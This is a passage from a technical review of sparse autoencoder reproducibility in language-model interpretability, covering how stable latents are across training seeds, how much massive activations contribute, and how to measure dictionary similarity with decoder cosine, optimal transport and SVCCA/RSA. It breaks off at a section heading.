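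Song and colleagues report the opposite ranking. Of the seven SAE types they trained on Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC. But in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that L1 SAEs shared more latents in all eight models where they compared the two, including Pythia-160M (78% against 49%).

The results may conflict partly because the two studies treated rare latents differently. Delisle and Tan counted only latents that fired on more than about one token in a thousand. Song and colleagues averaged over the whole dictionary, and note that their L1 SAE had many rarely active latents that lowered its score. Width, data and tuning also differed, so neither ranking holds for every setup. Most of the evidence favours L1 for latents that fire regularly.

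### How much comes from extreme activations

Delisle and Tan trace some of the instability to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. These values can cause most of the variance in a layer to lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, PC1 accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

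TopK does not determine how an SAE reconstructs such a direction. Suppose the activation is (10, 0, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0, 0) can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also do so, each with an activation of about 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. So can (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). If k is at least 2, all three solutions satisfy the TopK constraint equally well, yet any latent from the second has a cosine of only 0.36 with any from the third. An L1 penalty is lower for the first solution, because its activations add up to 10 rather than 16.7.

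This also makes ablation misleading. Removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes the reconstruction to (5, −6.67, 0). The edit halves the first coordinate and adds a large error to the second, which was zero. The latent therefore looks very important, even though another SAE may not have it.

In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, the 50 latents whose ablation did the most damage returned 5–11% of the time when the SAE was retrained, compared with 47–63% for the whole dictionary. Delisle and Tan then removed the first principal component (PC1) from the activations, trained SAEs on what remained, and added PC1 back to the output. The share of the top 50 that returned rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in all the models where the top 50 had been less reproducible than average. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where PC1 is less dominant, the top 50 were already reproducible.

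The type of ablation also affects how many latents return. When a latent's activation in GPT-2 was replaced with another of its own positive values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 returned even without the correction, compared with 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

Massive activations explain why lists of "the most important latents" can be so unreliable, but they don't explain most of the missing latents. Only about 1% of the latents in each model were partial copies of PC1. After the correction, 44–68% of the whole dictionary returned, about the same as before. The share that returned changed most in Qwen, where it rose from 48% to 61%, while in GPT-2 it fell from 47% to 44%.

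### Whether better training removes the rest

Several results suggest that instability is partly a defect of training. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change to the training method that made SAEs for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for Pythia-1.4B, with two seeds per setting:

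| Penalty strength | Latents that return | Active latents per token | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 64 | 22.8% |
| 0.3 | 71.8% | 63 | 22.8% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 62 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 50 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 8 | 53.5% |

The first nine points of gain in reproducibility came with no loss in reconstruction, so that part of the instability was avoidable in this setup. The last few points came from an SAE that fails to reconstruct most of what it should, so developers can raise reproducibility by making an SAE worse.

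Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% as the data increased. They had more success pooling latents from several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probability and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as the original dictionary, with far fewer unstable latents. However, the method requires training several SAEs first, and some of the chosen latents became less reproducible during the final training.

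As training data increases, an SAE's reconstruction becomes good well before its latents become reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million activations. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the proportion of latents shared with the reference was 2.2% at 5 million, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

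This experiment varied the amount of data but perhaps not the seed. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, SAEs with different seeds could overlap even less.

Shared starting weights are a general problem for these measurements. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examined archetypal SAEs, which tie each latent's direction to examples from the training data and had a reputation for stability. In the original comparison, every archetypal SAE started with the same decoder, so the dictionaries were identical before training. The paper recommends plotting the distance between dictionaries throughout training, because only SAEs that start apart and move together give evidence of convergence. Paulo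 and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs, including the pairs that Noël compared, may be partly due to the shared seed.

In theory, perfect training could make the dictionary unique. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem for data in which every activation is a combination of exactly k directions. If two dictionaries both reconstruct a certain set of such activations without error, and no two k-sparse codes give the same activation, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. But the set contains k × C(n, k)² activations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. With 16,384 latents and only two active at a time, that is about 36 quadrillion. A smaller set might be enough, but real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and nobody knows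 whether a model's activations have this form. The theorem shows that a dictionary with more latents than dimensions need not be arbitrary, but it doesn't imply that training on a real model will converge on the same dictionary each time.

### Whether the stable object is a subspace

Perhaps the individual latents change between training runs while the space they span stays the same. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) still span the same plane after both are rotated by 45°, but each rotated direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the nearest original. If no particular directions in a plane are special to the model, dictionaries trained from different seeds may represent that plane with different directions.

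Gerasimov and colleagues showed that latents can fail to reappear across seeds even when the data contain particular directions to recover. They generated 32-dimensional activations from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 features whose directions all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The space those latents covered was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

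The evidence from GPT-2 is consistent with this. A classifier trained to recognise the directions of unstable latents in one SAE worked about as well on another, so unstable latents in the two SAEs occupy similar regions. But these regions are large. The unstable latents had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions really uses, of about 60–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Even two random subspaces of 500 dimensions would overlap a good deal in this layer.

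Delisle and Tan measured such a baseline for a different group, the latents unusually aligned with PC1. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the overlap across seeds was 0.68 in GPT-2, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces of the same size. In Qwen, the overlap was 0.36, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces. The overlap exceeds chance in both models, but only slightly in GPT-2, and in Qwen it is far from complete.

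The subspace account also leaves out many latents. If 52% of the latents in GPT-2 are stable and 10% are unstable, the other 38% lie in between. Since the average reappearance probability is 0.75, at least about half of the failures to return must come from these intermediate latents. Stable latents return individually, so stability is not limited to subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that shared subspaces cause every unstable latent.

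### Is there a canonical set of features?

A canonical set would be a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* disputes that SAE latents are complete or that they cannot be broken down. Its experiments combined latents from SAEs of different sizes and showed that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. "Meta-SAEs", trained on the decoder directions of other SAEs, showed that latents from a large SAE often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

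Retraining an SAE tests whether its dictionary is unique. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. Their conclusion fits the evidence about whole dictionaries better than the other accounts do, because no correction so far has made a TopK dictionary return in full when retrained without losing quality.

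But a useful decomposition is not necessarily arbitrary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the labels still scored well. Reproducibility therefore reflects something about the trained model that the label scores in Heap and colleagues' experiments did not detect.

SAEs can disagree even when there are definite features to find. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. The best-matching 80 latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but two SAEs scored only 0.77 with each other because their spare latents differed. Agreement doesn't prove that the latents are correct, since different SAEs can share an artefact such as absorption.

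### What to claim and what to report

One dictionary is enough to support a claim about a particular latent or direction. If ablating a latent's direction changes the model's answer, that result stands even if no other SAE learns the latent. But training a single dictionary does not establish that its latents are "the features of the model", that the model lacks a concept, or that certain latents are the model's most important ones. For example, a researcher who has trained one SAE can say that it contains a latent that fires on Supreme Court citations, but needs other SAEs to say that such a latent usually appears.

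*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Song and colleagues make a similar recommendation and say that two or three SAEs are enough for a stable average. Where retraining is impractical, they suggest reporting its absence as a limitation. Crowding can serve as a rough substitute, but a predictor trained on one model family can fail on another. Lim and colleagues' predictor, trained on Pythia-70M, did worse than chance on GPT-2 until they rescaled its inputs.

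A single percentage is hard to interpret without the following details:

- **Seeds.** The report should give the number of SAEs and say whether the seed changed the starting weights, the order of the data or both.
- **Matching rule.** It should say whether the pairing was one to one, whether it used encoder rows, decoder directions or both, whether it kept the sign, and what threshold it applied. The same rule applied to SAEs for a random model gives a baseline.
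- **Share of latents.** The report should say whether this includes latents that rarely or never fire.
- **Share of activation energy.** This weights each latent by its mean squared activation, so that rare latents count for less.

If all decoder directions have length one, the energy share is

Σ mean(zⱼ²) over the latents that return / Σ mean(zⱼ²) over all latents

Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 latents return, and that they fire twice as often as the others and equally strongly. They make up 40% of the latents but carry 8,000/14,000, or 57%, of the energy. Massive activations can distort the energy share, because latents that rebuild PC1 have very large activations that partly cancel. Researchers should therefore also compute this share for SAEs trained without the PC1 component. The same applies to explained variance. One of the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained for Qwen explained 99.96%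 of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

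## Whether geometric similarity can show that two dictionaries are identical

If two SAEs share most of their latents, it is tempting to say that they have learned the same dictionary. The evidence would normally be a geometric score, such as the average decoder cosine between matched latents. A low score can show that two dictionaries differ. But even a perfect score can't show that they are identical, because very different dictionaries can reach the maximum. This is true even when both SAEs read the same layer of the same model and so share one activation space. (SAEs for different models need other measures.)

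### Four meanings of "the same dictionary"

Someone who calls two dictionaries the same could mean that:

- they have the same weights, apart from the order and scale of their latents
- they give the same code, or set of latent activations, on every input
- they have the same effects on the model under a stated intervention
- they are similar within a stated margin, on a stated measure and text

Order doesn't matter because the numbering of latents is arbitrary. Scale often doesn't matter because a latent's encoder and decoder can compensate for each other. Suppose latent j has encoder row e_j, offset b_j and decoder column d_j. Latent k in the other SAE has the same weights up to scale if some positive number s gives

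e_k = s e_j, b_k = s b_j, d_k = d_j / s

If latent k has s times latent j's encoder row and bias (s > 0) and 1/s times its decoder column, then in a ReLU SAE it is s times as active as latent j but writes the same vector. In a TopK SAE, this rescaling can change which latents fire. Suppose two latents have encoder values of 3 and 2, and the SAE keeps only the largest value. The first latent fires. Doubling the second latent's encoder row and bias raises its value to 4, so it fires instead, even if its decoder column is halved to compensate.

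Two SAEs with the same weights in this sense also have the same code, up to order and scale, and the same effects. However, SAEs with different codes can also have the same effects. In an earlier example, one SAE reconstructed (3, 0, 2) from two latents and another reconstructed it from a single latent along (0.83, 0, 0.55). Replacing the activation vector with either reconstruction gives the same model output. Two SAEs can also have the same code but different effects, because identical encoders can be paired with decoders that have unrelated directions.

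### The argument from geometry

An argument from a similarity score to identity needs these steps:

1. The score is high.
2. The score reaches its maximum only if the dictionaries are identical.
3. The observed score equals the maximum, within error.
4. Therefore, the dictionaries are identical.

If step 2 were true and the score were exact, a maximal score would prove identity. But each of the three premises has a problem. A score can be high for reasons unrelated to what the SAEs learned, different dictionaries can reach the maximum, and a score that is maximal only "within error" is compatible with real differences.

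### High scores without shared learning

One-to-one matching raises scores because it selects the pairing that makes them largest. Suppose two dictionaries have two latents each, and each of the four cosines between them is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. A pairing chosen in advance has an expected average cosine of zero. The better of the two possible pairings has an expected average of 0.0375, although the dictionaries have nothing in common. Larger dictionaries have many more possible pairings.

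*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) gives a far more extreme example. Yang trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M and compared the trained decoder with its random initialization. Under the best one-to-one matching, the cosine similarity was 0.895, even though the random SAE had learned nothing. In the TopK version, the random SAE's latents also fired on quite different tokens from the trained SAE's. When Yang matched latents by their activations on 50,000 tokens instead, the similarity was only 0.13.

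Yang gives two explanations for the high decoder score. The more plausible is that decoder directions move little during training, which fits the finding that the cosine between consecutive checkpoints never fell below 0.984. The other is redundancy, meaning that in such a large dictionary every direction has a close match. But 2,048 directions in 768 dimensions are too few for that, since the closest of that many random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.12 with a given direction.

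The score of 0.895 therefore shows that a shared starting point can inflate similarity, but it is not a chance baseline for SAEs with different seeds. Suppose two SAEs start from the same random decoder, and each latent ends with a cosine of 0.895 to its starting direction. If the two SAEs move in unrelated directions, matching latents will have a cosine of about 0.895², or 0.80. These pairs would pass the common threshold of 0.7 even though the SAEs had learned nothing in common.

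Matching can also inflate comparisons of other properties. Yang measured how consistently each latent fired on one part of speech, such as nouns, and tested whether this consistency early in training predicted consistency at the end. The correlation between scores at step 46 and at the end was 0.03 when Yang paired latents by index, and about 0.30 when Yang matched them by their activations. The consistency score is computed from the same activations used for matching, so matched latents tend to have similar scores even if no latent has kept its identity.

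The baseline also depends on the type of SAE. In Yang's L1 SAE, about half of the latents fired on each token, and the activations of the untrained SAE already had a matched similarity of 0.68 with those of the trained one, compared with 0.13 for TopK. The high L1 baseline mostly reflects overlap between frequently active latents, so a similarity of 0.7 would mean almost nothing for the L1 SAE, even though it would be far above the TopK baseline.

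### A perfect score for different dictionaries

Two dictionaries can reach the maximum geometric similarity without being identical. For example, two JumpReLU SAEs can have the same encoder rows and decoder directions, but with every threshold set to 0.5 in SAE A and 2 in SAE B. The table shows one latent on four tokens.

| Token | Encoder value | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|---|
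| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every latent in A has a counterpart in B with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, so any score that uses only decoder directions is perfect. But the latent fires on three tokens in A and on one in B, so a researcher who used it to find examples of a concept would get considerably different results depending on the SAE.

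Co-activation would reveal this difference, since it is 0.87 for the latent in the table. But even perfect scores on both decoder cosine and co-activation wouldn't show that two dictionaries are identical. Chanin's SAE with shuffled decoder directions has the same set of directions as the original, so the best matching by decoder cosine averages 1. It also has the same encoder, so the best matching by co-activation averages 1 too. Yet the shuffled SAE did much worse at causal editing.

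The two matchings pair different latents, but neither average shows this. Paulo and Belrose's rule would detect it, because the rule requires a latent to have the same counterpart by encoder and by decoder. But even that rule ignores size. Suppose SAE B has the same decoder directions as A and activations exactly half as large. Matched latents have a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 1, but B's latents contribute vectors half as long. B is not a rescaled copy of A, because its decoder columns are not twice as long to compensate for the weaker activations.

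Nearest-neighbour matching can fail in another way. Suppose a dictionary of 4,096 latents is contained in one of 16,384, and the 12,288 extra latents have an average cosine of 0.1 with their nearest neighbours in the smaller one. From the smaller side, every latent has a perfect match, so the average is 1. From the larger side, it is

(4,096 × 1 + 12,288 × 0.1) / 16,384 = 0.325

One-to-one matching doesn't solve this if researchers average only over matched pairs, because it pairs the 4,096 shared latents perfectly and leaves the other 12,288 out of the average. The one-sided score supports the claim that the larger dictionary contains every direction in the smaller one, which is useful but much weaker than identity.

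Two dictionaries of equal width can differ even when every latent in one has a perfect nearest neighbour in the other. Suppose dictionary A contains (1, 0) twice and dictionary B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both latents in A have a perfect match in B, but A has no counterpart for (0, 1). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found different latents with almost identical decoder directions within the same SAE, so near-duplicates like those in A do occur in practice. Researchers should therefore report nearest-neighbour scores both from A to B and from B to A, as well as how many latents one-to-one matching leaves unmatched.

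### The maximum within error

A score close to the maximum can hide large differences. With an average cosine of 0.99, 100 of 10,000 latents could have no counterpart, possibly including the one being studied. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.99, the difference between two matched unit vectors has a length of √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 0.14. Swapping one latent for the other at the same activation would introduce an error about 14% as large as the latent's contribution.

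A confidence interval for geometric similarity doesn't show that two dictionaries are identical. If the interval runs from 0.997 to 1, the data are compatible with identical dictionaries but also with different ones.

Rare inputs also make it hard to show that two SAEs produce the same code on *every* input. If the SAEs agree on all of n randomly chosen documents, they could still disagree on up to about 3/n of documents overall, at 95% confidence, which is 0.4% when n is 768.

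Confidence intervals can fail when a sample contains none of the rare documents that strongly affect the comparison. Suvorikova and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which 0.5% of documents were of such a type. The intervals were supposed to contain all the true values in 95% of samples. With 64 documents per sample, the rare type was absent from 145 of 200 samples, and in all 145 the intervals missed at least one true value. With 4,096 documents per sample, the intervals contained all the true values 93.5% of the time.

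### Energy-weighted optimal transport

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which lets a latent match a group and avoids several of these problems. The calculation has four steps.

Each latent's weight is its share of the SAE's activation energy (mean squared activation) on the chosen text. The weights are a_j for the first SAE and b_k for the second.

**Costs.** The cost of moving weight from latent j to latent k is

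c_jk = 2 × (1 − co-activation of j and k)

It is 0 if their activations are proportional and 2 if they never fire together.

**Plan.** A transport plan is a table P whose entry P_jk is the weight moved from j to k. Each row must add up to a_j and each column to b_k, so all the weight leaves the first dictionary and exactly fills the second. The method chooses the plan that minimises

Σ P_jk c_jk + ε Σ P_jk log(P_jk / (a_j b_k))

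The first sum is the transport cost. The second is a penalty that spreads the weight over more pairs, and the constant ε controls its strength. The penalty makes the best plan unique and lets it change smoothly with the data, which makes it possible to calculate confidence intervals for individual entries.

The score for the two dictionaries is the first sum alone. Each latent contributes the sum of its own row, so the same calculation shows which latents account for the disagreement.

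In a small example without the penalty, four tokens are equally common. SAE A has two latents, and SAE B splits A's first latent into two.

| Latent | Activations on the four tokens | Energy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best plan moves 0.4 of the weight from A1 to B1, 0.4 from A1 to B2 and 0.2 from A2 to B3. The co-activation of A1 with either of its parts is 0.71, so the transport cost between them is 0.586 per unit of weight. The total transport cost is 0.8 × 0.586 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.47.

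The plan correctly splits A1 between B1 and B2, but the cost is well above zero even though B1 and B2 together do exactly what A1 does. The percentages also depend on which latent is the reference. All of B1's weight comes from A1, but that is only half of A1's weight.

A cost of zero would not prove that two dictionaries are identical. When decoder columns have unit length, neither the weights nor the costs depend on the decoder directions, so Chanin's shuffled SAE would have a cost of zero against the original when ε is zero. Suvorikova and colleagues also describe a version that computes the costs from decoder cosines, but their experiments use co-activation.

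### Five small dictionaries

The most detailed experiment used TinyStories-1M, a very small language model that writes children's stories. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five TopK SAEs with 64 latents each, changing only the SAE's seed. They compared all ten pairs on two sets of 768 story openings, one about animals and one about family. The table shows averages over the ten pairs, next to the value for a dictionary compared with itself.

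| Measure | Compared with itself | Animals | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, one-to-one matching | 1 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Decoder cosine, nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 100% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Co-activation, one-to-one matching | 1 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Latents with a co-activation of at least 0.7 | 100% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Transport cost, ε = 0 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
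| Transport cost, ε = 0.30 | about 0.38 | 1.028 | 1.054 |

These dictionaries are not identical on any of the measures. At a matching threshold of 0.7, they share 1% of their latents by decoder direction and about 30% by firing. The closest of 64 random directions in this model's 64 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.3, so the decoder scores are only modestly above chance.

The last row shows why researchers need to report the cost of comparing an SAE with itself. At ε = 0.30, even an exact copy has a cost of about 0.38 because the penalty moves weight away from the perfect matches, so a high cost may come largely from the penalty. The effect can be severe in larger SAEs. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with themselves at ε = 0.10, only 28–29% of the weight stayed on the same latent for Pythia-160M, compared with 77–81% for GPT-2 small.

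The main question in this experiment was whether the dictionaries disagree more on one topic than on the other. At ε = 0.30, the average cost was 0.026 higher on family stories, about 2.6% of the cost on animal stories. The intervals depend on which source of variation they include:

| Source of variation | SAEs | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5 | 0.023 to 0.030 |
| SAE seeds | 5 | 0.016 to 0.037 |
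| Documents and SAE seeds | 20 | 0.022 to 0.031 |

The document interval applies only to these five SAEs. Differences between SAE seeds contributed about twice as much standard error as the documents did. Comparing five SAEs in pairs gives ten scores, which are not independent because each SAE appears in four of them. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore estimated the seed variation by leaving out one SAE at a time.

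The mismatch is higher on family stories mainly because they shift energy towards latents that already matched poorly, rather than because latents match less well. Changes in the energy weights account for about 64% of the increase, and changes in co-activation account for 36%. If every latent has equal weight, the difference is only 0.0014, with an interval that includes zero.

The plan can match latents partially. Latent 21 in one SAE and latent 13 in another both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories at ε = 0.10, the plan assigns 98.75% of latent 21's weight to latent 13, but this makes up only 54.76% of latent 13's weight.

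The two percentages describe the same amount of weight, so latent 21 must have about 55% as much weight as latent 13. Latent 21 could not fill more than that share of latent 13, even if the two fired in exactly the same pattern. The lower percentage therefore reflects the difference in energy and doesn't show that latent 13 split and latent 21 is half of it. Researchers would need the co-activation to tell whether latent 21 is a part of latent 13 or a weaker copy.

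### Larger models

Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the topic comparison on three larger models, using SAEs with 3,072 latents, ten SAE seeds per model, and ε = 0.10.

| Model | Family minus animals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.0004 | −0.0023 to 0.0032 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.0011 | −0.0014 to 0.0035 |
| Pythia-160M | −0.0016 | −0.0049 to 0.0016 |

All three intervals include zero, so the effect found in the smallest model does not clearly appear in these models. The intervals are for the difference in disagreement between two topics, and two SAEs could disagree badly on both, so the result does not show that the dictionaries are identical or even similar. If someone had set a margin of 0.005 beforehand, the intervals would support a claim that the difference is negligible, since all three lie inside it. However, the intervals for TinyStories-33M and Pythia account only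 for SAE seeds, not for the uncertainty from the choice of documents.

A total difference near zero can also hide changes that cancel each other. In an earlier run with five SAEs for GPT-2, the change in co-activation raised the cost on family stories by 0.0027, while the change in weights lowered it by 0.0029. Both intervals excluded zero, but the total difference was −0.0003.

Another analysis looked at which latents cause the disagreement. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents in each SAE by energy on separate, neutral stories and divided them into groups with about 50%, 40% and 10% of the energy. Across the three larger models and two widths, the group with 50% of the energy accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost. The group with 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40%. (These are averages over five SAEs, without confidence intervals.)

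The high-energy group had only 6–11 latents in GPT-2, and these often fired on punctuation and common function words. An energy-weighted score therefore gives half its weight to a handful of latents that few researchers would want to study. If the 10% group had no counterparts and everything else matched perfectly, the cost without a penalty would be only 0.2 on a scale up to 2. Dictionaries in which every latent has a co-activation of 0.9 would have the same cost.

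Zhang and Wang argue that equal weights, by contrast, hide problems in the latents that dominate an SAE's output. Across the SAEs they examined, the ten latents that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. An average over thousands of equally weighted latents would barely change if those ten were wrong. Researchers should therefore report scores under both weightings, or separate scores for high-energy and low-energy latents.

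### What geometry can support

Geometric measures can rule out identity, because two dictionaries with the same weights must score perfectly on every measure that ignores order and scale. If the score is lower by more than rounding error, the dictionaries are not the same. For a transport cost with a penalty, the baseline is the cost of comparing a dictionary with itself. For the small SAEs on animal stories, the cost is 1.03 and the baseline is 0.38, which rules out identity.

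Two dictionaries with a low geometric similarity score can still have equal effects, since different latents can add up to the same reconstruction. Researchers have to run the intervention to test whether the effects are equal.

A comparison can also show where dictionaries disagree. In the TinyStories-1M experiment, the team used half of the documents to select the ten latents, out of 320 across the five SAEs, that contributed most to the topic difference. Those ten accounted for 17% of the difference on the other half. Latents for family words raised the cost on family stories, while latents for punctuation and animals lowered it.

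Geometry can support a claim that two dictionaries are similar within a margin, using the equivalence test described earlier. The claim has to specify the measure, the matching rule, the weights, the text and, for optimal transport, the value of ε. The text matters even when the SAEs are fixed. In TinyStories-1M, the share of weight that one latent sent to another differed between the two topics in 91 of 120 tests, after correction for multiple testing.

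For some purposes, no margin on an average over the dictionary is strict enough. A team that wants to swap one SAE for another in a monitoring system might require the latent it relies on to fire on the same tokens 99.9% of the time, and a high average wouldn't show that it does.

### Evidence of literal identity

Researchers can establish that two SAEs have the same weights by comparing the weights directly. For an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2,304-dimensional activations, the encoder and decoder contain about 75 million numbers, which a computer can compare in seconds. Researchers should first check that both SAEs take activations from the same place in the model and use the same activation function. For a ReLU SAE, they can then scale every decoder column to length one and adjust the encoder to compensate. After pairing the latents, they use the same pairing to compare encoder rows, decoder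 columns, offsets and thresholds, which reveals both the changed thresholds and the shuffled decoder.

Saving a copy of a dictionary at lower precision changes its numbers slightly. In a TopK SAE, this can change which of two latents with nearly equal activations fires, as rounding did in Bal's audit. Someone who finds such differences can claim that the dictionaries are equal within a stated tolerance, but not that they produce the same code on every input.

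Provenance records can also establish identity. If two teams downloaded the same file and neither trained it further, they have the same dictionary, and matching checksums confirm it. Different checksums don't prove that the dictionaries differ, because reordering the latents changes the file but not the dictionary.

A record that two dictionaries were trained with the same recipe is weaker evidence that they are identical than a record that one was copied from the other. Two runs with the same code, data and seed can still differ because hardware may carry out the arithmetic in a different order. When Suvorikova and colleagues repeated their TinyStories-1M computation on a second GPU, individual costs changed by up to 0.0003, which is negligible for most purposes but means the results were not identical.

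The following sentences match the evidence to the claim:

- After a full comparison of parameters: "The two SAEs have the same weights, apart from the order and scale of their latents."
- With records of a shared file: "Both teams used the same released dictionary, without further training."
- With a perfect nearest-neighbour score from one side: "Every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary also appears in the larger one."
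- With a high one-to-one score: "Matched latents have an average decoder cosine of 0.97, and 4% of latents have no match above 0.7."
- With an equivalence test: "On this text, the two SAEs' transport cost exceeds the self-comparison cost by less than our margin of 0.05."
- With a score clearly below the maximum: "The dictionaries are not identical, and latents with low energy account for a third of the measured difference."

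## Comparing features between models with different coordinates

Decoder cosine compares two directions in one activation space, so it means nothing between two separately trained models. The residual stream has 2,304 coordinates in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so a direction from one has no dot product with a direction from the other. Equal dimensions don't solve the problem. If someone renumbers the coordinates of a model's residual stream and reorders the weights that read from it and write to it, the model's output stays the same, but a latent that wrote (1, 0) may now write (0, 1). The cosine between the two is zero, although the model does exactly what it did before. Two separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same numbering. (A fine-tuned model is different, because it starts with its ancestor's coordinates.)

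Researchers compare features between models with different coordinates by matching latents that fire on the same text, by learning a map between the two activation spaces, or by training one dictionary on several models. Each method adds an assumption and can itself produce some of the agreement found between the models.

### Matching by firing, then comparing arrangements

Co-activation can still match latents between models, because it compares their activations on the same tokens and doesn't use coordinates. After pairing the latents, researchers can test whether the two sets of decoder directions have the same arrangement, for example whether latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

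Suppose three latents in model A point at 0°, 30° and 90° in a plane, and their matches in model B point at 90°, 120° and 180°. Every matched pair has a cosine similarity of 0, while A's third latent has a cosine similarity of 1 with B's first, which is not its match. Yet the angles between latents are the same in both models, because B's latents are A's rotated by 90°.

Three common measures are unchanged by such a rotation. Let the rows of X be the decoder directions of n latents from one model, and let the rows of Y be the decoder directions of their matched latents from the other model, in the same order.

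**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** lists the distances ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ between all pairs of rows in X, makes the same list for Y, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

**Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA)** first reduces X and Y to their main directions of variation. It then finds the weighted sum of X's reduced coordinates and the weighted sum of Y's that correlate most strongly across the n pairs. It repeats this for the next most correlated sums and averages the correlations.

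**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** subtracts the mean from each column and computes

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is high when the dot products between rows of X resemble those between rows of Y.

RSA, CKA and SVCCA all give 1 in the example above. They differ when one arrangement is a stretched copy of the other. Stretching changes the distances and dot products, so it lowers RSA and CKA, but the correlation step of SVCCA can undo the stretching.

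### The first large comparison

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied SVCCA and RSA to pairs of related models, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. They matched each latent in one model to the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most on the same web text, which required both models to use the same tokenizer. They then discarded pairs in which a latent fired most strongly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner.

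As a control, they shuffled the remaining pairs and recomputed the scores. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Scores were highest in the middle layers, and almost every pair of layers after the first scored above the shuffled baseline.

A rank correlation of 0.195 means that the distances in one model account for only about 4% of the variance in the ranks of the distances in the other. The SVCCA score is probably so much better because SVCCA compares very few directions. Over n unrelated pairs, the correlation between one coordinate from each model has an average size of about 0.8/√n. With k coordinates from each model, SVCCA uses the most correlated combinations, which raises the average to roughly √(k/n).

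Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for related words, and the shuffled scores for these groups closely fit the one-coordinate formula. For 24 latents about emotions and 228 about time, the formula gives shuffled scores of 0.16 and 0.05, and the reported scores are 0.15 and 0.05. With ten coordinates, they would be about 0.65 and 0.21. An SVCCA of 0.70 therefore seems to describe agreement along one or two main directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

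### What selection does to the score

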